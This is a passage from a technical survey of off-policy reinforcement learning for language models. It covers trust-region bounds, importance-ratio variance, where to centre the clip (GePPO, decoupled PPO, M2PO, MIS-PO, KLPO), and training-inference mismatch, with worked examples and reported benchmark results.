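With δ = 0.01 and p = 0.8, the first token's ratio can rise to 1.17. After 100 tokens the prefix ratio can reach 3.5, or 1.013 per token if the change is spread evenly. The passage with a ratio of 1.05 at every token would reach the limit at the tenth token. But if the first 99 tokens hadn't changed, the 100th alone could have a ratio of 3.5. EPIC thus allows larger single changes late in a response, which agrees with the adaptive bound, to which late changes contribute less.

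Li, Wu and colleagues also state a guarantee of monotonic improvement, but it adds little because their theoretical objective equals the true gain. Any update that doesn't lower the objective therefore can't lower performance, with or without a trust region. The objective is hard to estimate from a limited number of responses, because products of thousands of ratios vary enormously. The practical algorithm avoids this by taking the t-th root of the prefix ratio and then clipping it, and it gives every token in a response the same estimated advantage. With these changes, the objective no longer exactly equals the true gain.

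The evidence for EPIC is therefore experimental. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with EPIC on heavily off-policy data scored 6.5 percentage points higher across four mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained with GSPO. EPIC performed comparably to GRPO with routing replay, and the process that coordinates training used 77.5% to 93% less memory because it did not have to store routing records.

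## Which assumptions off-policy samples break

The improvement guarantee assumes that the update starts from the policy that generated the data. This assumption fails if a trainer reuses old rollouts or adds text from another model. Below, μ is still the behaviour policy, π_k is the current policy, where the update starts, and π is the new policy.

### States that another policy reached

TRPO can use some data from other policies. Schulman and colleagues let the actions in the surrogate objective come from any distribution q that gives nonzero probability to every action the old policy might take. The trainer weights each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under q. In the vine method, they found that a uniform q worked well for Atari games, where it sometimes explored better, while sampling from the old policy worked well for robots.

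In the earlier two-token example, a response earns 1 if its tokens differ. After an A, a new policy that picks A 45% of the time has an expected advantage of −0.05. If q picks each token half the time, the ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.60) + 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.40 = −0.05, which matches the expected advantage.

The states must still come from the old policy, because the ratio doesn't correct for the actions that led to them. In a response by another model, every token after the first follows text that model wrote. This is why, in the earlier example, the surrogate predicted a loss of 0.03 instead of a gain of 0.015 when another policy wrote A as the first token 90% of the time.

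Suppose an update in this example raises the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.40 + x, and the first tokens come from a policy that writes A with probability m. The surrogate then overestimates the gain by 2x × (0.40 + x − m), which in absolute value is twice the step times the distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy. With on-policy data, m is 0.40, which gives the earlier error of 2x². With m = 0.90, a small step has a true gain of about 0.4x and an error of about −x, so the prediction has the wrong sign however small the step is.

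Iwaki and Asada (2017), in *On- and Off-Policy Monotonic Policy Improvement*, proved a general bound of this kind for a mixture of on-policy and off-policy data. The penalty for the off-policy share depends on the product of two distances, one between the new and current policies and the other between the new policy and the behaviour policy. They conclude that a sufficiently small step and a suitable mixture can guarantee improvement. The mixture matters because the on-policy penalty shrinks with the square of the step, while the off-policy penalty shrinks only in proportion to it.

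Correcting the states exactly requires the product of all earlier ratios, which *EPIC* calls the prefix ratio. In the example, the trainer would multiply the second-token terms by 0.45/0.90 = 0.5 after an A and by 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 after a B. Those terms then add up to 0.9 × 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 5.5 × 0.05 = 0.005. Adding the first token's 0.01 gives the true gain of 0.015.

### Actions that the behaviour policy never takes

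If μ always opens with A, reweighting its samples cannot account for responses that open with B. The ratio for A is 0.45/1, so the trainer estimates the new policy's expected advantage at the first token as 0.45 × 0.12 = 0.054. The true value is 0.01, because the new policy also picks B 55% of the time, and B has an advantage of −0.08. The trainer can detect the problem from the average ratio, which should be 1 but is 0.45.

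In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021) assume that μ can take every action that π can, and note that this holds for common types of policy. A language model also gives every token a positive probability, but many text generators drop the least probable tokens before sampling, which sets their probabilities to zero.

A positive probability can also be too small to help. Suppose μ picks a token once in ten million visits to a state and π would pick it 10% of the time, so the ratio π/μ is a million. A batch with 10,000 samples from that state will miss the token 99.9% of the time, and otherwise one sample will have a weight of a million. The estimate is right on average over batches but badly wrong in almost every one.

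*Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) tests a partial remedy, the balance heuristic, on simulated robots, using data from several recent policies. The heuristic divides an action's new probability by its average probability under all the policies that supplied data. Suppose an action has probability 0.50 under the current policy and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.01 under three older ones. For a sample from the oldest policy, the ordinary ratio starts at 50. The average probability is about 0.25, so the balanced ratio starts at about 2, and with four policies it cannot start above 4. But the balanced ratio also starts at about 2, rather than 1, for a fresh sample of the same action. PPO's clip may therefore exclude some new data from the very start of the update.

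### The variance of long products

The exact correction for a long response multiplies hundreds or thousands of ratios. Suppose each ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, so that it typically differs from 1 by about 10%. Most of these ratios would be within PPO's clip range of 20%. The average square of one ratio is 1.01. If the ratios are independent, the average square of the product of 1,000 of them is

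1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000.

Under μ, a token's ratio averages 1 in every state, so the result is the same without independence as long as the ratio's variance is 0.01 in every state.

The effective sample size shows how much data this leaves. For responses with weights w it is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The effective sample size equals the actual number of responses when all the weights are equal. If seven responses have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 20, it is 27² / 407, or about 1.8. For a large sample with an average weight of 1, it is the number of responses divided by the average squared weight. In the 1,000-token case, 21,000 responses therefore have an effective sample size of about one.

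The average squared weight is only 2.7 at 100 tokens but about 5 × 10¹⁷ at 4,096 tokens. To keep half of the effective sample at 1,000 tokens, the ratios could typically differ from 1 by only 2.6%. Using one ratio per token avoids this variance but doesn't correct for how often the two policies visit each state. Capping or clipping the product reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with rollouts up to 10 updates old. The researchers weighted each response by the full product of its ratios, capped at 8. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the two policies jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. This order fits their explanation that a few responses dominated the updates, but doesn't prove it, because a policy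 that drifts for some other reason would also reduce the effective sample size.

### Advantages that belong to another policy

An advantage depends on how the policy acts afterwards, so the same token can be a good choice for one policy and a bad one for another. Suppose an older copy of a model worked through a problem half the time and guessed the other half. Working through it succeeded 20% of the time and guessing 30%, so the advantages were −0.05 and +0.05. The current model succeeds 80% of the time when it works through the problem and still 30% when it guesses. If it still chooses each equally often, the advantages are now +0.25 and −0.25, but the old rollouts would push it towards guessing.

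Weighting each token by its own importance ratio doesn't fix this, because the later tokens determine the reward. A trainer can reweight the rest of the response too, but that brings back the long products of ratios. It can instead estimate the current policy's values with a separate network, which GRPO lacks.

Montenegro and colleagues accept the old advantages and calculate what they cost. Their bound includes an additional penalty of

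(4R(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)) × average of the largest total variation between π_k and each older policy,

where R is the largest possible reward at one step. With R = 1 and a discount of 0.99, an average distance of 0.01 costs about 8. The update can't reduce this penalty, because it doesn't depend on the new policy. The bound can therefore lie below the true performance even when the policy doesn't change. The original argument needed the two to be equal there, so maximising this bound no longer rules out a decline.

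### A start outside the trust region

The original theorem and the version by Achiam and colleagues both hold for any two policies π and μ. With off-policy data, μ is the policy that generated the data, so both theorems guarantee an improvement over that policy and not over the current model. If the older copy that generated the data solves 30% of problems and the current model solves 50%, an update with a guaranteed success rate of 31% could still lower the current rate by 19 percentage points. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which studies training on a fixed dataset, makes this point and derives a separate bound for later updates.

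A guaranteed improvement over an expert would be valuable, but the penalty is too large to provide one. Suppose an expert opens with A 40% of the time and always finishes with the other token, so it always earns 1. The current policy still picks A with probability 0.4 for each token. The two policies' probabilities for the second token differ by 0.4 after an A and by 0.6 after a B. The surrogate, computed with the expert's states and advantages, correctly gives the current policy an expected reward of 0.48. But the two-token bound then subtracts 4 × 0.6² = 1.44, which leaves a guaranteed reward of −0.96, even though no response can earn less than 0.

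This bound is highest when the new policy copies the expert exactly, since that removes the penalty and earns the maximum reward. So a trust region around a perfect expert leads the policy to imitate the expert. In this example the policy can't copy the expert exactly, because it must use the same probabilities for both tokens.

The penalty is much larger for long sequences. If the total variation distance between an expert and the current model averages 0.1 per token over 1,000 tokens, the average-distance bound of Qi and colleagues subtracts 4 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 400 from a reward of at most 1.

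The starting distance from μ also affects how TRPO and PPO update the policy. If TRPO's constraint is centred on μ, the current policy may already violate it, in which case the optimiser must first move back towards μ. In PPO, a token whose probability was 0.2 under μ and is now 0.3 has a ratio of 1.5 before the first step. The clip immediately removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive, but if the advantage is negative, the gradient remains and is 1.5 times as large as for a token sampled from the current policy. Montenegro and colleagues found that, with ordinary ratios, the share of samples already outside the clip range at the start of training grew with the age of the data.

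*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight language model, describes a filter that drops a response with a negative advantage if the KL divergence between the policy that sampled it and the current policy exceeds a threshold. The developers found that this improved stability in some otherwise unstable training runs.

Some methods aim to improve on μ. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) describes objectives that use old samples without importance ratios and limit how far the learned policy moves from μ. This makes sense if μ is a recent copy of the model, because improving on μ is nearly the same as improving on the current policy.

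### A bound relative to the current policy

Queeney and colleagues proved a bound that measures improvement over π_k even when another policy generated the data:

J(π) − J(π_k) ≥ (average of r × A_k) / (1 − γ) − (2γC / (1 − γ)²) × average TV(π, μ).

Here r is the ratio of π to μ, A_k is the current policy's advantage, and C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. Both averages are over data from μ.

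The proof has three steps:

1. Apply the performance-difference identity to π and π_k, which makes the current policy the point of comparison.
2. Replace the new policy's state frequencies with those of μ. The error is at most C times the total difference between the two sets of frequencies, divided by 1 − γ.
3. Limit that difference using the average total variation between π and μ, as Achiam and colleagues did.

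Only the last two steps involve μ, so μ can be any policy with sufficient coverage. If the policy doesn't change, its expected advantage over itself is zero, so C and the right-hand side are also zero. Maximising the bound exactly therefore can't reduce performance, as in the original theorem.

The bound may still fail to guarantee an improvement. For a small step, both C and the predicted gain are proportional to the step, so if μ is far away, the penalty shrinks along with the gain. In the two-token example, if μ opens with A 60% of the time, the surrogate is flat and the bound can't guarantee a gain from any update.

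Queeney and colleagues then apply the bound to each of the last M policies and take a weighted average. The result is still a valid lower bound, so one update can use data from all of them. The advantages must be those of the current policy, and every policy in the mixture must be close to the new one.

### How GePPO reuses data

Their algorithm, GePPO (generalized proximal policy optimization with sample reuse), makes four changes to PPO.

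First, it centres the clip on the current policy's ratio instead of 1. For the token that went from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio starts at 1.5. With a clip range of 0.1, the limits are 1.4 and 1.6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.28 and 0.32. Old data can therefore contribute to the update, and the clip again discourages large steps from the current policy.

Second, GePPO uses a smaller clip range. A policy from i updates ago can differ from the new one by up to i + 1 consecutive steps, so GePPO divides PPO's range by the weighted average of i + 1. In the experiments, the last four policies have weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from newest to oldest, so the average is 2 and the range falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

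The smaller steps don't have to slow learning down. PPO collects 2,048 simulation steps for each round of training, while GePPO collects 1,024 and trains twice as often. The policy can therefore move equally far for the same amount of new data. Each GePPO round has an effective sample size of 1,024 / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 3,413, two-thirds more than PPO's 2,048. (This counts only the unequal mixture weights. Variation in the importance ratios would reduce it further.)

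Third, GePPO uses V-trace to estimate the current policy's advantages from old data. V-trace starts from a value network's prediction and adds corrections from later steps, multiplying each correction by a product of ratios that are individually capped at 1. The cap stops the product from growing, but the product can still shrink quickly. Twenty ratios of 0.9 multiply to 0.12, so the estimate then depends mostly on the value network.

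Finally, GePPO adjusts the learning rate because the clip can't limit the first gradient step. It lowers the rate by about 3% when the estimated total variation from the current policy exceeds half the clip range, and raises it when the policy moves much less than that.

### Experiments with sample reuse

Queeney and colleagues compared GePPO with PPO on six simulated robots, with five runs of a million steps on each:

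| Robot | PPO, final score | GePPO, final score | Steps GePPO needed to match PPO's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 136 | 195 | 230,000 |
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,450 | 410,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,223 | 3,903 | 540,000 |
| Walker | 3,041 | 3,502 | 630,000 |
| Ant | 1,227 | 1,576 | 790,000 |
| Humanoid | 972 | 1,345 | 850,000 |

To isolate the effect of the adaptive learning rate, they also used it with PPO. Averaged over training, GePPO scored 31% higher than ordinary PPO and 32% higher than adaptive PPO. With a wider network, PPO became unstable and its performance on the hopper and walker declined during training. GePPO's lead over ordinary PPO grew to 63%, but its lead over adaptive PPO was 34%, about the same as before. Most of the extra benefit with the wider network therefore came from controlling the step size. The remaining lead of about a third isn't due to old data alone,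 because GePPO also trained twice as often.

*Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2022) extended the approach by applying the same bound to PPO, TRPO and VMPO, a method that reweights the sampled actions by their advantages and then fits the policy to them. On 28 control tasks, the best of the three generalised algorithms beat the best of the three originals on 19 and lost on 2, and no algorithm learned anything on the other 7. Both losses were small, with scores of 32 against 34 and 852 against 866.

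The gains were largest when rewards were rare. Reuse helped on all six of the tasks where learning occurred and a random policy received a reward less than 1% of the time. On one of these, swinging up a pendulum, the score rose from 73 to 199 with PPO and from 160 to 346 with TRPO. Reuse lets the same rare success contribute to several updates. However, the comparison somewhat favours the generalised algorithms, because Queeney and colleagues tried three settings of the mixture for them and reported the one with the best final performance.

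Montenegro and colleagues tested more directly whether the old data or the additional updates were responsible. They kept PPO's tuned settings and its ordinary clip, and they didn't recalculate old advantages. In the simpler of their two versions, each ratio uses the policy that generated the sample. These are its final scores, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
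| PPO | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| PPO with 4 times as many updates | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| PPO with 8 times as many updates | 392 | 415 | 3,940 |
| Data from 4 policies, 4 times as many updates | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
| Data from 8 policies, 8 times as many updates | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |
| Data from 4 policies, same number of updates | 2,820 | 2,810 | 5,760 |
| Data from 8 policies, same number of updates | 3,030 | 2,750 | 5,360 |

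More updates using only fresh data ruined performance on the walker and hopper, so the extra updates can't explain the benefit of reusing old data. When the number of updates was equal, data from four policies clearly improved performance on the half-cheetah, but the confidence intervals for the walker overlap.

Reusing old data can become harmful, as it did on the hopper. When training used data from eight policies and made eight times as many updates as PPO (2,560 per round instead of 320), only 8 samples in each minibatch of 64 were fresh, and the score fell below PPO's. With the same eight policies but PPO's number of updates, the score stayed slightly above PPO's. This suggests that the damage came from repeated updates on old data as well as from the age of the data. The pattern on the hopper was the same with the balance heuristic, and neither version was consistently better across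 tasks.

These results also suggest that moderately old advantages are usable without V-trace, but Montenegro and colleagues leave a comparison of the two approaches to future work.

### Limits of the repair

Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that the clip enforces their trust region only approximately and that the constant in the penalty may be too large for a practical guarantee. It is too large with the discount of 0.995 and the clip ranges from their 2021 experiments, which make the worst-case penalty about 40 times the largest possible loss for both GePPO and PPO. They also note that a larger effective sample and larger total policy movement don't guarantee better performance, so the support for their mixture weights comes from the experiments.

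In the 2022 paper, Queeney and colleagues state that their bound supports reusing data only from recent policies, and they leave methods that store millions of old samples to future work. GePPO keeps its old data relevant by limiting every update made since the data were collected. This doesn't work for solutions from a separate expert, because no series of small updates connects the expert to the current model. A trainer could reduce the penalty by giving the expert's data a small weight in the mixture, but this would reduce their contribution to the surrogate objective by the same factor.

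## Stale and mismatched rollouts: where to centre the trust region

Training systems for language models often let the gap between the data and the current policy grow much larger than GePPO does, and part of that gap doesn't come from updates. Developers therefore have to choose an anchor, the policy at the centre of the trust region. The anchor can be the behaviour policy that generated the data or a more recent copy of the model, and experiments with these two choices seem to contradict each other.

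### How a model's own rollouts become off-policy

Making several updates with each batch causes a little staleness, but asynchronous generation can add far more. A synchronous trainer waits for every response in a batch, so hardware sits idle while the slowest ones finish. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *Prosperity Before Collapse* that even a small batch of attempts at programming tasks can take more than 100 minutes to generate, because the model interacts with its environment over 80 times. An asynchronous system keeps generating with an older copy of the model while the trainer updates the current one. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *COPC* that their asynchronous method completes training steps 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

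The training-inference mismatch would remain even if the trainer never reused old data. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two causes. Inference and training programs use different GPU routines for the same calculation, and a single routine may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. The differences between the two programs' log-probabilities were small on average but reached about 1 for a few tokens, a probability ratio of about 2.7.

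To test whether such errors matter, the researchers wrote an inference program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one update per batch, so the data were never stale. With ordinary inference software, the training reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753, so the mismatch alone can ruin a training run.

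*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the effects of software differences and policy updates on the importance ratio. Suppose the inference software gave a token a probability of 0.20, the training software gives it 0.22 with the same parameters, and the current model gives it 0.33. The importance ratio is 0.33/0.20 = 1.65, the product of a numerical factor of 0.22/0.20 = 1.1 and a policy lag of 0.33/0.22 = 1.5. In the paper's experiments, the numerical factor stayed roughly constant while the lag grew with each update.

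### The decoupled objective

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, noticed that PPO uses the old policy for two purposes, to correct for off-policy data and to centre the clip range. The correction requires the behaviour policy μ, but any recent policy can be the centre. They call this centre the proximal policy, π_prox, and maximise the average of

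(π_prox / μ) × min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), with r = π / π_prox.

If π_prox equals μ, this is ordinary PPO. Another version replaces the clip with a penalty and maximises the average of (π / μ) × A − β × KL(π_prox ‖ π).

If the clip range is 0.2 and the anchor is the behaviour policy, the probability of the token in the example is already above its upper limit of 0.24, so the token has no gradient if its advantage is positive. If the anchor is the current model instead, the token gets a correction weight of 1.65 and its probability can rise to 0.396.

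The drawback is that this anchor moves with the policy. If each of ten batches raised a token's probability by 20%, the probability would grow by a factor of 6.2 without any update exceeding the clip range, even though the off-policy bounds penalise distance from the policy that generated the data.

The decoupled objective is still in use. *Sherpa* (2026) applies it in AReaL, an asynchronous training system. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) recommends it for replaying stored responses, because anchoring to the behaviour policy would tie each response to a different old version of the model.

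### Stale data in Procgen games

Hilton and colleagues tested the anchors on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They stored each batch for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. Each iteration had 65,536 game steps, and they ran each setting with four random seeds.

- With the recent policy in both roles, even slight staleness made training highly unstable, because the importance ratios were wrong.
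- With the behaviour policy in both roles, learning was unnecessarily slow when the data were slightly stale, but the extra stability helped when they were very stale.
- With the decoupled objective, performance hardly fell until the data were about 8 iterations old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

They conclude that a trust region works by controlling how fast the policy changes, so the policy's distance from the behaviour policy is irrelevant. But that distance may matter when the data is very stale, since staying close to the behaviour policy helped in their own experiments with such data.

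### Mismatched software in the DPPO tests

Qi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the anchor. In their test on 1,460 solvable problems, MiniRL, a decoupled method with a recomputed anchor, collapsed just as the methods without a trust region did. To recompute the anchor, the trainer runs its own software over the finished responses before the first update. Switching the KL version of DPPO to a recomputed anchor was enough to make the training-inference mismatch grow until performance collapsed. They recommend anchoring at the behaviour policy, which also saves about 25% of the training compute by avoiding recomputation.

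Qi and colleagues also looked for the updates that cause the damage. In an unstable method with importance ratios but no mask, they blocked updates only for tokens with a negative advantage whose probability was at least 0.5 lower than under the behaviour policy. This stabilised training, although such updates never made up more than 0.5% of all updates. With a threshold of 0.8 instead, training still collapsed. They suggest that strongly penalising a token the model had found probable may damage its knowledge, but they didn't test this explanation.

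A threshold of 0.5 relative to the recomputed policy also failed. If updates within the batch had caused all the large drops in probability, this threshold would have blocked them too. At least some of the harmful gaps must therefore have come from the difference between the two programs.

### Do the results conflict?

The two experiments concern different mismatches, since the two anchors differed only because of the updates made between them in the Procgen tests, and only because of the software in the DPPO tests, where their parameters were identical. At the first update on a batch, the ratio to a recomputed policy is exactly 1 however much the programs' probabilities differ, so it doesn't measure numerical mismatch. A recomputed anchor can still limit the size of each new update, which was enough in Procgen with moderately stale data.

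*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares the anchors directly, using GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with problems from the same sanity test:

| Setting | Training reward |
|---|---|
| No mismatch (VeXact) | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Behaviour-policy anchor | Fell to about 0.4 |
| Recomputed anchor | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to near zero after step 1,665 |

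Centring the trust region on the behaviour policy avoided total collapse but didn't fix the problem. The trainer still computes gradients with its own software, and an update that raises a token's probability in that software may not raise it in the inference software. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

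The recomputed anchor also hid the problem. For the first 700 steps, the estimated KL divergence stayed close to that of the VeXact run, even though the reward was already falling. Developers who monitor KL divergence need to calculate it from the probabilities that the inference software recorded.

*Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against relying on the anchor alone. In a run of 1,840 steps anchored to the behaviour policy, the most extreme importance ratios eventually exploded. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this anchor averaged 64.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for ordinary GRPO with a recomputed anchor. The anchor wasn't the only difference, because the behaviour-anchored version also used one ratio for the whole response. The paper's own method, which adds small random noise to the model's internal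 activations during updates, averaged 67.5%.

DPPO may have succeeded with the same anchor because numerical errors affect its divergence much less than they affect the ratios of rare tokens.

### The importance of the correction weight

Some failures of the recent anchor come from leaving out the correction weight π_prox/μ. Li, Zhou and Lan trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles for 40 steps, while the copy that generated the data kept its initial parameters. PPO with the recent policy used for both π_prox and μ ended with zero accuracy, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training. The same combination made training unstable in Procgen.

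The usual correction is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio but caps the weight, often at 2. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes importance sampling as the standard remedy for the mismatch and truncation as a trade-off that reduces variance but adds bias. For example, if a token has probability 0.001 under the policy that generated it and 0.01 under the policy being trained, its weight should be 10, so a cap of 2 shrinks its update to a fifth of the uncapped size.

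Score centring removes a bias that appears when the sampling policy differs from the policy in training. Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and increasing a parameter makes A more likely and B less likely. The gradients of their log-probabilities are +0.4 and −0.6, which average to zero on the trainer's own samples. If the sampler picks each token half the time, the average is −0.1, so a constant advantage of +1, which should have no effect, would lower A's probability. Score centring subtracts this average. In the Countdown test, truncated importance sampling raised accuracy to 20.9%, and adding score centring raised it to 32.0%.

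Li, Zhou and Lan combine these ideas in a method that centres the numerical error and clips only the policy lag. The training software computes the anchor's probabilities from the sampler's parameters, so numerical error can't trigger the clip. The method also sends the sampler fresh parameters when the effective sample size falls below half. It scored 31.7% in the test above, no better than the simpler combination. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, sending fresh parameters prevented collapses that clipping alone didn't prevent.

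Qi and colleagues found that two methods collapsed earlier in training with truncated weights than without them, possibly because the cap mostly affects rare tokens. Their test used fresh data with numerical mismatch, so it doesn't contradict the benefit of truncated weights on stale data.

### When the clip has no effect

A comparison can also omit the trust region by accident. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and updated the sampler only every 96 steps. A baseline labelled PPO with clipping peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy, then fell to between 10% and 28%. The baseline used a recomputed anchor and made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and the clip never removed a gradient, even as the KL divergence between the sampler and the current model reached 7 to 9 per token.

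With truncated importance sampling, accuracy stayed at 76% to 79%. Every ratio in the clip was still 1, so the correction weight prevented the drop over these 100 updates without a working trust region. A small penalty for distance from the initial model may have helped, though the failed baseline had the same penalty.

Pan had originally set out to test SAN, a method that doesn't need the sampler's probabilities, and it beat both baselines at first. Three further mistakes affected the comparison:

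- A script overwrote the random seed for truncated importance sampling, so its three runs all saw the data in the same order.
- A queue meant to simulate staleness trained on its first batch 33 times. After Pan fixed this, the final reward with truncated importance sampling rose from zero to 0.70.
- Two variants of SAN used a different loss from the one in their description.

After the corrections, the SAN methods and truncated importance sampling performed about equally well in the main training system, but SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in a smaller single-GPU setup. Pan proposes seven checks, including logging each ratio against the probability that the sampler recorded, counting the distinct batches used and comparing methods seed by seed. A clip that never activates while the KL divergence grows is a clear warning sign.

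### Data that are 256 updates old

Zheng and colleagues tested much greater staleness by storing every response for 256 updates before training on it once. GRPO, with its clip anchored at the behaviour policy, remained stable but lost accuracy. Without the clip, accuracy first rose well above clipped GRPO's, sometimes matching training on fresh data, then collapsed. The stale data therefore contained useful information that the clip was discarding, but training still needed some limit.

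They examined 90 million tokens from one of these runs and found that large ratios were most common where the model was uncertain about the next token. These are often the points where a solution changes direction, so clipping them may remove much of what the model could learn.

The M2PO method limits the average of (ln r)² over a batch to 0.04, where r is the ratio to the behaviour policy. If the average exceeds this limit, M2PO masks the tokens with the largest values until the average falls below it. Like PPO, it considers only tokens that the update would push further from the behaviour policy. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 3, the average is 1.21/100 = 0.012, so M2PO keeps all of them, whereas PPO would clip the last one. Squaring also prevents opposite changes from cancelling. For example, ratios of 2 and 0.5 give an estimated KL divergence of zero but an average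 (ln r)² of 0.48.

These are the average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

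On the largest model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens in the stale data and M2PO masked 0.06%. M2PO's improvement over GRPO on equally stale data is large and consistent. The table has no results for M2PO on fresh data, so it doesn't show that M2PO performs as well on stale data as on fresh data. Zheng and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks, which inflates all the scores and can hide a later decline.

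AReaL's decoupled method, which uses a more recent anchor, became unstable with data this stale. This agrees with the Procgen result that a behaviour-policy anchor helps when data are very old. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with uncertain tokens by adjusting the trust region to the model's uncertainty at each position. Its method remained stable with data up to 30 versions old and matched synchronous GRPO while running 2.6 times as fast.

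None of these limits corrects stale advantage estimates, so Hu and colleagues also apply clipped ratios to those estimates. Their method beat the best asynchronous baseline by 2.0 percentage points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 points on search tasks. It did worse on both without this correction.

### Filtering and regression instead of weighting

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 196 billion parameters, avoids importance weights altogether. Its method, MIS-PO, discards samples with a large mismatch and treats the rest as on-policy. It calculates the ratio x between the training software's probability for each token at the start of the update and the inference software's, then applies two filters:

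- It drops a token if x is outside the range 0.5 to 2.
- It drops the whole response if the geometric mean of x is outside the range 0.996 to 1.001.

The second range still allows the product of the ratios to be anywhere from 0.018 to 2.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens, because small differences accumulate. Neither filter depends on the policy being updated, so MIS-PO doesn't limit how far the updates on a batch move that policy. StepFun keeps this movement small by making only four updates per batch.

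In a comparison over about 5,000 steps on an internal model, MIS-PO's gradients were much less noisy than PPO's, and it reached a higher reward. StepFun also found that mixture-of-experts models were more stable when they routed tokens with high confidence. Models that routed with low confidence needed stronger measures, such as routing replay or strictly on-policy updates.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, keeps the anchor at the sampler but changes how the model learns. The method, KLPO, starts from the policy that maximises the expected advantage minus β × KL(π ‖ μ). That policy has an exact formula:

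π*(a) = μ(a) × exp((A(a) − c) / β),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-token example, the old policy opens with A 40% of the time, and the advantages are +0.12 for A and −0.08 for B. With β = 1, the target probability of A is 0.449.

Taking logarithms gives β × ln(π*/μ) = A − c, so KLPO can train the model by regression to make the two sides equal. The gradient contains no importance weight to clip, and a ratio of 900 appears only as its logarithm, 6.8.

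Zhang proves that one response per prompt gives an unbiased gradient without a value network, which suits long tasks with tools. However, the target improves on the old sampler, using that sampler's advantages, so it can be worse than the current policy. If the data come from several older versions, the model learns a compromise between their targets. Errors in the recorded probabilities still affect the result. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so it is unclear whether KLPO is more stable in practice.

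### Are four updates per batch too few?

Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) argue in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* that trainers discard data too early. They generated 16 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics prompts and trained the model repeatedly on this fixed set. The model needed dozens of updates, rather than the usual four or so, to get the full benefit, but by then it had moved far from its starting point.

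Their method separates learning from restraint. It first trains a teacher on the batch with only weak limits. Then it returns to the old policy and trains a student with PPO's clip, using

ln(π_teacher / π_old)

as each token's advantage. The student learns which tokens the teacher made more probable, while the clip keeps it near the policy that generated the data.

On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best teacher raised the average score on five benchmarks from 68.5% to 72.9%, and its student reached 73.3%. GRPO on the same data reached 69.0%. Even a ruined teacher that scored 36.4% was useful, because the difference between two of its checkpoints provided a signal that raised the student to 71.1%.

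Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with new batches and measured the KL divergence from the original model. After two batches, the student averaged 73.6% on three competition sets, up from the original model's 67.9%, with a KL divergence of 0.026. Training without distillation reached 74.0% after two batches, but with about twice the divergence (0.054). The student rose to 76.4% after a third batch, but the runs without distillation stopped at two, so it is unclear whether the smaller divergence made this improvement possible.

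## Putting expert traces directly into the RL objective

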